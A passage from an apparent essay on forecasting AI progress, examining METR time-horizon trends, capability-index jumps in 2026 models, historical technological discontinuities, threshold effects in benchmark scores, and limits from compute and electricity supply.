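A score of this kind mostly measures how well a curve fills gaps in the period it already covers. It is of little use for judging forecasts of later years, when the curves diverge. The reanalysis concludes that "priors rule here", meaning that a forecaster's choice of curve depends mainly on their earlier beliefs. This was even clearer with a fifth curve, in which ability becomes infinite on a definite date. After the fit, the range of plausible dates was the same as the range assumed at the start, so the data had contributed nothing.

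This supports Ge and colleagues on fragility but does not support a bend in 2025. The power law allowed for growth slower than an exponential, but the data did not favour that version. The saturating curve therefore probably scored well because an S-curve can imitate the other shapes over the period with data, not because growth had visibly begun to slow.

The same analysis also started a dispute over how long the horizons are. The analyst argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because hard tasks lower the chance of success on a randomly chosen task more than easy ones raise it. METR researchers replied in the comments that their method already accounts for most of this effect, and a statistician working with METR had built a similar model whose 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. The analyst withdrew part of the criticism. The dispute has little bearing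 on whether the curve is bending, because the stricter definition delays a one-month horizon at 80% success by 11 to 20 months, depending on the curve, but does not change the curve's shape.

### What the models of 2026 showed

When curves fit past data equally well, data not used to fit them can tell them apart. The first such test came before Ge and colleagues had published. Their data end with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 19 November 2025. METR's next measurement of a leading model, published a month later, was for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On the same set of tasks, METR estimated its time horizon at 289 minutes, about 40% above the ceiling of 207 minutes. This result alone proved little because the confidence interval ran from 110 minutes to 21 hours.

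The larger task suite that METR adopted in January 2026 raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%, so a fair test of the S-curve should raise the curve's ceiling by a similar amount, to about 320 minutes (5.3 hours). On 3 March METR also corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction lowered its January estimate for Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 293.

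With the correction, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, more than twice the adjusted ceiling. Its confidence interval went down to 5.3 hours, so the S-curve could be right only if the true figure was at the very bottom of that interval. Cotra, who works at METR, also counted successes directly. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. These results make a true horizon near the bottom of the interval less plausible, but they don't prove a 12-hour horizon, because a system with a shorter one would also sometimes succeed on long tasks.

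The test then ran out of hard tasks. METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called for much longer tasks. So from May to November, people could reasonably say that Mythos Preview was better than its predecessors, but not by how much, and they could not rule out from the chart alone that growth had started to slow.

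Kinniment and colleagues added the longer tasks in their update of 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the main figures from the news site The Information: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour working week is more than seven times the adjusted ceiling. No plausible error in METR's measurements is that large, so the S-curve with an inflection point in June 2025 is wrong.

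METR's original trend was not a good predictor either. The table projects Opus 4.5's corrected horizon of 4.9 hours in November 2025 forward a year, using the three doubling times METR had published by January 2026.

| Projection | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| S-curve, with its ceiling adjusted for the new tasks | at most 5.3 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days (the trend since 2019) | 18 hours |
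| Doubling every 131 days (since 2023) | 34 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days (since 2024) | 84 hours |
| Reported for GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours |

The long-run trend, which METR rounds to a doubling every seven months, gave less than half the reported figure. The trend since 2023 came closest, but nobody could have known in January which starting year to choose, and the highest of the three forecasts is nearly five times the lowest. The November tasks also differ from those used for Opus 4.5, so the table supports only rough comparisons.

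Cotra had faced this choice on 14 January, when forecasting the longest horizon at the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised the central guess to 24 hours, in case the faster recent pace was real, and gave a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed 40 hours. By early March, after a single new model, Cotra considered the forecast much too low. With weeks of the year left, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was already about 40 hours.

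Some people who accepted the fast pace also expected it to end soon. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis written after METR's January update, estimated that growth among the models of 2024 and 2025 was about tenfold a year. It predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, made up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. The period covered by the prediction has a year left, and the predicted change is a return to slower exponential growth, not a plateau.

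### How reliable is the doubling time?

The conclusion about 2025 depends on METR's measurements, so it matters whether a flaw in them could have produced the growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the weakest part of those measurements, the time people need for each task. METR treats these times as exact, although some come from only a few attempts and others are estimates for tasks that no person completed.

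When ErnestScribbler carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation, the horizons' confidence intervals widened by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

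As with Barry's corrections, an error that affects all the systems alike leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error changes the doubling time only if it differs between short and long tasks. Suppose the recorded horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, doubling every four months. If the longest tasks really take people 40% less time than recorded, the horizon actually rises to only 9.6 hours and doubles every 4.9 months.

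ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, an error of this kind that cannot be checked with the public data. The times recorded for hard tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the true horizons of the newest models would be longer than reported. Barry worries that METR has overestimated the lengths of many of the longest tasks, which would make the true horizons shorter than reported. Either error could shift the doubling time by weeks. But to make a plateau look like the growth METR reported, the error would have to grow about tenfold every year, which is far more than anyone has suggested.

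The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is not a good explanation either, because the leading models had passed it by early 2025. If it had been the main source of the rapid growth in horizons, that growth should then have slowed, but it sped up. Nguyen and Fithian recommend checking the relation again whenever a test is extended to longer tasks, as METR's now has been, because there could be another flat stretch among tasks that take days.

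The most serious challenge from outside METR's tests comes from data on ordinary work. Naam compares estimates of METR's 80% horizon with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For 1 September 2026, the estimated horizon for the best models was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest. The slower growth matters for this dispute because a lower level alone would not show that horizons are levelling off.

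Four months at one company is a short record, and staff may give the models harder jobs as the models improve, which would keep the figure down. But if the slower growth persists, METR's curve could keep rising much faster than the usefulness it is supposed to indicate.

### A later levelling-off

Ge and colleagues used a more elaborate model, which put the bend later. It treated a system's horizon as a product of the underlying language model's capability and the gains from training it to reason, each following its own S-curve. In the model, the inflection point was 21 November 2024 for the underlying capability and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning gains. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened, so the February results for Opus 4.6 could not test its main claim.

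The November results count against this forecast too. At the long-run doubling time of 196 days, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes would have grown to a little under six hours by June 2026. In the model, reasoning's contribution could at most double after its inflection point, which takes the horizon to about 12 hours, or somewhat more if the underlying part was still improving. A working week is well above that. But getting the date and the level wrong does not refute Ge and colleagues' argument that gains from reasoning will run out at some point, and that growth will then slow unless another breakthrough of similar size takes over.

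The new data also can't show how close the next bend is. Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours, doubling every 3.6 months, and following a logistic curve with a ceiling of 400 hours, about ten working weeks. Growth would have slowed by only 10% since the start of the curve, less than the uncertainty in METR's published doubling times, but the inflection point would be only about ten months away, in the autumn of 2027. With a ceiling of 4,000 hours, roughly two years of one person's work, growth would have slowed by 1% and the inflection point would come in late 2028.

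## Jumps, trend breaks and successive waves

The curves in the dispute over METR's data were all smooth, each following a single formula throughout. But an invention can suddenly raise a technology's performance or change the technology's rate of improvement for decades, and either would surprise a forecaster who had fitted a smooth curve to the earlier data.

A new result can land far above the old curve for four reasons. A jump is a rise in level far larger than the earlier trend would give in the same time. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress. In a threshold effect, the ability improves steadily, but the measure doesn't show the improvement until the ability passes some point. Finally, a new method may start its own S-curve while the old method's curve flattens. One surprising result isn't enough to tell which of these has happened, so each needs its own test.

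| Departure from the curve | Test |
|---|---|
| Jump in level | Later results lie on a line parallel to the old trend, but higher |
| Trend break | Later results move further and further from the old trend |
| Threshold effect | A finer measure of the same ability rose smoothly through the apparent jump |
| New method | Systems that use the method follow a different curve from systems that do not |

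They can also occur together, since a new method may bring both a jump and a faster trend.

### Sizing a jump in years of progress

We can't judge whether a rise of 200 units is large until we know how fast the measure normally rises. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a historical survey by a group that studies the future of AI, therefore expresses jumps in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years.

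AI Impacts calls a jump large if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new result fell outside it. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives went from about half to twice the power of TNT per unit of weight over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress.

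Such cases are rare. Of the 38 historical trends that AI Impacts examined, 12 (32%) contained a large, robust jump, and ten events accounted for all of them. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% is more like an upper limit than an estimate for technology in general. On average, only 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps. Another survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumes that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would leave 8%.

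The size of a jump depends on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years early relative to an exponential trend in the size of warships. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and it was only 11 to 13 years early relative to a hyperbolic trend.

AI Impacts also found large jumps in 11 of 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the height of buildings, but in none of the six that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job. Builders can maximise one feature by sacrificing others. The *Great Eastern*, for example, never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The pattern is weak because the second group has only six trends, but it is a reason to check whether a record on one AI benchmark comes with gains on others.

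Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of even ten years. The rating of the best chess program rose from 1984 to 2018 without such a jump. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the current wave of AI research, did not produce one either, but AI Impacts had only two years of earlier contest results to compare it with.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5.2

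Ten years is too coarse a unit for recent AI, and months are more useful. At the pace of the past two years, ten years of progress would be about 140 points on the ECI, while the best model of November 2026 is about 48 points above GPT-4 from March 2023.

In April 2026, alongside Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic's leading models had been gaining 13.6 points a year on this index. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend, or about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later that month, was only 1.0 point above the trend, within the margin of error.

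To check for a trend break, Anthropic drew one line through its leading models before a chosen date and another through those after it. Depending on the date, the later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep. The range is wide because the later line was based on a handful of models, and because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic said it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue.

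Claude Mythos 5, released two months later, provided a first test. It scored 161.3, 2.4 points above the best version of Mythos Preview. Two months at the old pace would have added 2.3 points, while the two faster rates would have added 4.2 and 9.7. Anthropic concluded that its models were still following the old trend line, shifted up by the Mythos Preview jump. That is the most natural reading, but the result doesn't rule out the lower of the two faster rates. Mythos 5's 95% confidence interval ran from 157 to 165, which excludes the score of about 169 expected at the higher rate but includes the 163 expected at the lower one.

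The likely causes also suggest a jump. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on that model's documentation, attributes the excess to Mythos Preview's larger size. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have given the model more computing power than the trend in computing power would predict. If so, the lead may shrink as computing power returns to trend. The jump may also be partly an artefact, if Anthropic optimises its models for its internal benchmarks. Anthropic credits specific advances that human researchers made without significant help from earlier AI models, but has kept the details secret.

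A jump for one company is not necessarily a jump for the field. Epoch AI has fitted a trend to record-setting models from all developers, using data from 1 September 2026. At release, Claude Opus 4.6 was about two points below that trend and Opus 4.7 about four points below. Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use, was half a point above it. Much of the apparent leap on Anthropic's chart was therefore Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 161.7 in April, less than a point below Fable 5.

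Jumps can also be larger in one kind of work than overall. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

The field as a whole rose further above its trend in November. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 an ECI score of 174, a new record. The trend fitted in September implied about 168 for the model's release date.

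| Model | Index | Points above trend | Months early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic's | 1.0 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's | 5.8 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | ECI | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | ECI | 6.1 | 5 |

Five months is a substantial difference. Time horizons have roughly doubled with every 5 points on the ECI, so 6 extra points correspond to tasks more than twice as long.

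The score of 174 lies at the top of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval. If nothing had changed, about one record-setting model in twenty would score that high. The score could therefore reflect an unusually good model on an unchanged trend, a jump, or the start of a trend break. Each would lead to a different record score a year later.

| Explanation of the score of 174 | Expected ECI record in November 2027 |
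|---|---|
| Unusually good model, old trend continues | about 182 |
| Jump, then the old pace of 14 points a year | about 188 |
| Trend break, with the pace doubling to 28 points a year | about 202 |

Single models often score several points above or below the trend, so one new record might not be enough to tell the first two cases apart, though it should be enough to tell either of them from the third.

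### The trend break of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) searches for trend breaks more systematically. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, so it could show both a jump and a change of pace. A third was a line that could bend once, wherever the data favoured it. The other five could bend only upwards. Some curved gently, while one, the hyperbola, rose towards infinity at a definite date.

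The researchers judged the curves by their forecasts. They fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, compared its predictions with the later models, then moved the date forward by one model and repeated the process. They had decided beforehand to rely mainly on the errors over the six months after each cutoff date. Because the test is out-of-sample, a flexible curve gains no advantage from fitting noise in the early data.

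The two separate lines did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index taken together. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. In the later ECI data, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for the rest in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the old pace. The slope for reasoning models was 14 points a year, compared with 6 before. By the definitions used here, this is both a jump and a trend break.

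The study does not establish exactly how fast progress became, because several of the upward-bending curves predicted individual measures almost equally well. It also does not isolate the cause, because developers began to train models to reason at about the same time as they expanded reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power per answer.

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests the benchmark's unusual conditions may explain this, since a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. But the other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so the speed-up may be smaller in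 work that is harder to check. Lewis's suspicion that newer benchmarks exaggerated the acceleration of 2024 also applies to the ECI and the mathematics index, which combine tests of different ages.

None of the eight curves was a logistic, so the study did not test for a ceiling. It could still have detected a slowdown, because the line for reasoning models could have come out flatter than the line for other models, and the line with one bend could have bent downwards. On three measures the data favoured a steeper line instead. This is good evidence that progress had not slowed by early 2026, but it does not show how long the faster pace would last.

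### When steady progress looks like a jump

In 1919 two British airmen, John Alcock and Arthur Brown, made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, flying about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 351 years in the speed at which a military payload could cross the ocean, yet aircraft speed had been improving gradually. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, which liners did not average until around 1909. Grace calculates that if the Wrights' aircraft had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend. No aircraft could fly the necessary 1,600 miles until 1919, so sixteen years of gradual improvement appeared in the record as a single jump.

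Researchers have argued over a similar effect in language models. In a widely cited 2022 paper, quoted in *Emergence* (2025), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance up to a certain size, then improved sharply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding as examples. If abilities really appear this way, forecasters could not predict them from smaller models.

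Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring method could create the sudden rise. Suppose a problem has ten steps, a model gets each step right with the same probability, and the grader accepts only a fully correct answer. The score is then that probability raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each step | Share of answers fully correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
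| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's accuracy on each step of a task can improve steadily while its score on the whole task stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up. Many of these sudden rises disappear with a smoother measure, such as the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains that Schaeffer and colleagues were arguing that improvement becomes more predictable when measured differently, not objecting to strict scoring as such.

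*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on multi-step problems. Their scores were close to zero until the computing power used in training reached about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, then rose abruptly. The researchers used the other 14 models to predict how well the five best would do at each step, and the predictions were accurate for every step except the last. That step was a simple division, which is unlikely to be something only the largest models can do, so the researchers suggest that errors from the earlier steps had accumulated.

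Scoring does not explain every case. Du and colleagues compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, instead of by their size. They found that some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a threshold, even with smooth scoring. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that some discontinuities remain when the measure changes. For example, repeated training runs of the same model can fall into two groups, one with an ability and one without it. Loss is also an unreliable guide, because two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in what they can do.

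Forecasters should look for a finer measure before concluding that an ability appeared suddenly. The threshold still matters, because a ten-step calculation with one mistake may be useless. The user's experience therefore does change quickly when accuracy per step rises from 80% to 95%.

### Open problems in mathematics as a threshold

In 2026, AI systems solved a run of open problems in mathematics, including some famous ones. A count of solved problems can jump like this even when ability improves steadily, because partial solutions usually don't count and mathematicians have already solved most of the easy problems. An AI system could therefore progress from school mathematics to the level of a good doctoral student without solving any well-known open problem.

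Suppose an index of mathematical ability rises by a steady 14 points a year, and 100 open problems have difficulties clustered around 175. A system at level C can solve a share σ((C − 175)/4) of them. With the index at 150, 164, 178 and 192 in successive years, the system would solve 0, 6, 68 and 99 problems. Someone who followed only the number of solved problems would see almost no progress for two years and then a sudden jump, although ability rose at the same pace throughout.

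FrontierMath scores behaved in much the same way. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 88%. On the ECI, the two models are 12.5 points apart, less than a year of progress at the whole field's trend rate. Most problems in the hardest tier seem to be fairly similar in difficulty, so a model that can solve some of them is close to being able to solve most.

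If a sudden success is a threshold effect, finer measures should have risen smoothly over the same period. The ECI was close to its trend in the summer of 2026 and about five months ahead of it in November. Steady progress past a threshold therefore probably explains much of the sudden success in mathematics, perhaps along with a modest jump. But the ECI covers many abilities besides mathematics, and an unreleased model has no public score, so a gain specific to mathematics could be larger than the index suggests.

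Milestones that take a measurable amount of time are easier to track. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it in a form a computer can check. The black-hole problems can be solved for the first time only once, but developers can compare how long later models take to formalise the same proof.

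The forecast depends on whether ability has jumped or steady progress has passed a threshold. If ability has jumped, we should expect unusual results in other fields too. Under the threshold explanation, the burst of results may be confined to problems near that level of difficulty, and the next burst will come wherever many valuable tasks lie just beyond the reach of present systems. The results are equally real under either explanation, just as Alcock and Brown's flight was real even though aircraft had improved gradually.

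### Airspeed, and what happens when one method runs out

A long period of growth may consist of several S-curves, each belonging to a different method. The airspeed record is an example. Propeller aircraft had trouble getting much faster as they approached the speed of sound, because propellers lose efficiency when their tips move that fast. An S-curve fitted to their speeds might have given a good estimate of that ceiling, but the ceiling did not apply to jets. According to AI Impacts, the record rose by 16 miles an hour per year until 1956, when a British experimental jet, the Fairey Delta 2, beat it by 19 years' worth of progress. After that it rose by 129 miles an hour per year.

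A new method can also change the pace of progress without a noticeable jump. The land speed record rose by 1.8 miles an hour per year before jet-propelled cars arrived and by 164 miles an hour per year afterwards. Yet no new record came more than ten years earlier than straight-line progress across the records would predict. The early jet cars were only a little faster than their rivals, but their builders could keep improving them.

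Even a ceiling derived from theory may apply only to the existing method. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when very cold. In 1957 physicists developed a theory of how they work, and took it to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 researchers found a new class of ceramic superconductors, and by 1988 the record temperature for superconductivity was about 125 kelvin. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year before the new materials, and rose by 5.7 kelvin a year with them.

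*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* applies the idea of successive waves to AI. Ge and colleagues suggest that larger models and more data produced the earlier growth, and that training models to reason took over as those gains slowed. Their two-part model multiplies these contributions, because reasoning is useless without a good underlying model but greatly improves one. They also prove a theorem about a product of any number of S-curves:

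f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, k is the number of technologies, and α, which must be at least 2, is the time between one inflection point and the next. Each factor grows at a rate of 1 long before its inflection point and hardly grows long after it. When quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add, so with three technologies the product grows at a rate of about 3 at first, about 2 between the first and second inflection points, and about 1 between the second and third, and then levels off.

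Overall growth thus continues until the last curve bends, but it slows at every bend. A single logistic curve has a ceiling of twice its level at the inflection point, but applying this rule to the product of several curves can badly underestimate the ceiling. If α is 4, the ceiling of the product is about 330,000 times its level at the first inflection point, 113 times its level at the second and twice its level at the third. Doubling the current level therefore gives the right answer only if no further technology is still growing.

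In the theorem, all k technologies grow from the start, so it leaves out the arrival of new methods. The two-part model is more realistic here because reasoning has no effect until developers introduce it. In such a model, overall growth can hold steady or even speed up when a new method arrives.

The ECI data only partly fit this account. Reasoning models followed a separate, steeper line, as expected of a new method. But the line for other models had not visibly flattened when developers switched to reasoning models. The last non-reasoning model to set a record, GPT-4.5 in February 2025, scored two points above that line. Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model, so these data cannot show whether gains from the older approach were about to run out.

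### Will another method arrive?

Suppose each new method multiplies capability by ten over three years and then stops helping. If a successor is ready every three years, capability grows a thousandfold in nine years and ten-thousandfold in twelve. If no fourth method arrives, growth stops after year nine. The first nine years of data are the same in both cases, so the record of past waves doesn't show whether another will follow, just as early data from a single S-curve doesn't show where its ceiling is.

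Ge and colleagues therefore interpret METR's exponential trend as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep coming. They accept that this is a reasonable extrapolation, since breakthroughs have been common in AI over the past decade, but say it isn't guaranteed to hold. They leave the question of whether breakthroughs will continue to people who know the field, because it can't be answered from a curve.

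Sometimes the next method takes a very long time to arrive. Egyptian builders raised the record height for a structure from about 13 metres to 146.5 metres within roughly a century. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. Nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years, although warships had been growing along a curve that, if extended, would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The airspeed record that a jet set in 1976 still stood decades later.

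But a new method may be visible before it affects the main record. Grace gives the example of intercontinental missiles. An unpowered missile must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, many times faster than the aircraft of the 1950s. Rockets were also improving faster than aircraft. Anyone following both trends could have predicted that the speed record for delivering weapons across the ocean would leap as soon as rockets had the range, even though the record had so far risen only gradually, as aircraft improved. Similarly, researchers were already prompting language models to work through problems step by step in 2022, two years before OpenAI released models trained to do it.

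## Forecasting from causes, limits and base rates

Forecasters who expected missiles to break the record for crossing the ocean had studied rockets, because they couldn't have predicted this from past records alone. AI forecasters can likewise study what drives AI progress, estimating how long its inputs will keep growing and whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. If they know too little about either, they can use a base rate, such as how long trends usually last.

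### Why steady progress needs exponentially growing inputs

A language model's training loss, its error in predicting text, falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power, or "compute". Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. A simple one is

L = L0 + a · C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute used in training, and a and b are constants found by experiment. L0 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model can predict text perfectly. The rest of the loss falls as a power of compute, and b is small, so each improvement takes much more compute than the last. If b is 0.05, cutting the rest of the loss by a tenth takes about 8 times as much compute, and halving it takes about a million times as much.

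The table compares two developers with this value of b. One multiplies its compute by five every year, while the other adds a fixed amount every year.

| Year | Compute, multiplied by 5 | Reducible error | Compute, plus 4 | Reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 92 | 5 | 92 |
| 2 | 25 | 85 | 9 | 90 |
| 3 | 125 | 79 | 13 | 88 |
| 4 | 625 | 72 | 17 | 87 |

The second developer has not cut back, but its progress slows sharply after the first year. A forecaster who saw only the error might think the method had stopped working.

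Loss is not the same as capability, so Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled time horizons directly. Their formula is

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

The growth rates are logarithmic, and γ is a constant. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers can get the same result from half the compute. Researchers improve it by running experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas get harder to find. In the model, algorithmic efficiency therefore soon grows at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast.

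To check their theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line but levelled off slightly for the largest models. The researchers call this consistent with the theory but not decisive.

Under OpenAI's own 2025 projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the forecast date for a one-month horizon at 50% success moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the delay was seven years.

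The effect of slower compute growth depends largely on whether improving algorithms requires growing compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The next table uses these figures to show how slower compute growth would lengthen METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

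| Growth in compute per year | Doubling time if algorithms improve as before | Doubling time if algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 2.5× | 4.7 months | 6.3 months |
| 1.5× | 6.2 months | 14 months |
| None | 8.2 months | horizon stops growing |

If compute grew more slowly, progress would slow in both cases, but it would plateau only if compute stopped growing and algorithms also stopped improving.

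The rule that the horizon grows in proportion to compute has already failed to predict one change. The horizon's doubling time fell from about seven months to under four, but nothing suggests that compute began to grow nearly twice as fast. Reinforcement learning may explain part of the difference. A developer that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can raise that amount tenfold by moving chips from other work. Once the share is large, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute, which is why *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown.

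### How long can the inputs keep growing?

Recent growth rates differ along the supply chain.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5× | since 2020 |
| Computing capacity of the largest AI data centre | 3.3× | since August 2024 |
| World's total AI computing capacity | 3.3× | since 2022 |
| New AI computing capacity sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |
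| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3× | since mid-2024 |
| Power capacity of US AI data centres | 1.6× | 2025 to 2030, projected |

All these figures come from Epoch AI. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives the total, and Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* gives the quarterly figure. Epoch AI also tracks the largest site by computing capacity, and its *AI data centers* gives that site's power.

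Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips, which has grown faster than the supply of electricity. More efficient chips explain part of the gap, and longer training runs may explain some more. The largest runs have probably also taken a growing share of the world's chips, which cannot go on indefinitely. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the world's total computing capacity grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year. If the largest run used 3% of the world's capacity today, the largest run in about five years would need all of it.

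Growth in quarterly additions of new chips has already slowed once, from about sixfold a year in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT, to 2.5-fold. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, and chips that serve customers are not available for training.

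Electricity is the input with the clearest timetable. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, cites Epoch AI's projection that American AI data centres will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 by 2030. At the same pace they would need 500 gigawatts by 2035, more electricity than all American customers now buy. Large gas turbines commonly take more than five years to arrive, and high-voltage transformers have been taking at least as long, so a transformer ordered today might arrive at the end of 2031. When Bloomberg counted in the spring, only a third of the 12 gigawatts of data centre campuses planned for 2026 were under construction.

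Solar panels and batteries are quicker to install, and some in the energy industry expect them to fill the gap. Horton, who worked on energy policy for the British government, thinks they could supply a 100-megawatt site but not one of several gigawatts, because large private networks need the same scarce transformers. Manufacturers could build more factories, but they remember the early 2000s, when expected demand disappeared and one of the largest, ABB, had to close plants.

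Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. That rate cannot last long, because three more years of it would multiply revenue by 512.

Horton cites an estimate that spending on data centres is about $800 billion a year. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Patel (2026) expects AI investment to total more than $10 trillion by the end of the decade, and discusses whether the borrowing could cause a debt crisis. If that total covers 2026 to 2030, spending would have to rise by nearly 50% a year. For new computing capacity to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, each dollar would also have to buy about 1.7 times as much capacity as it did the year before.

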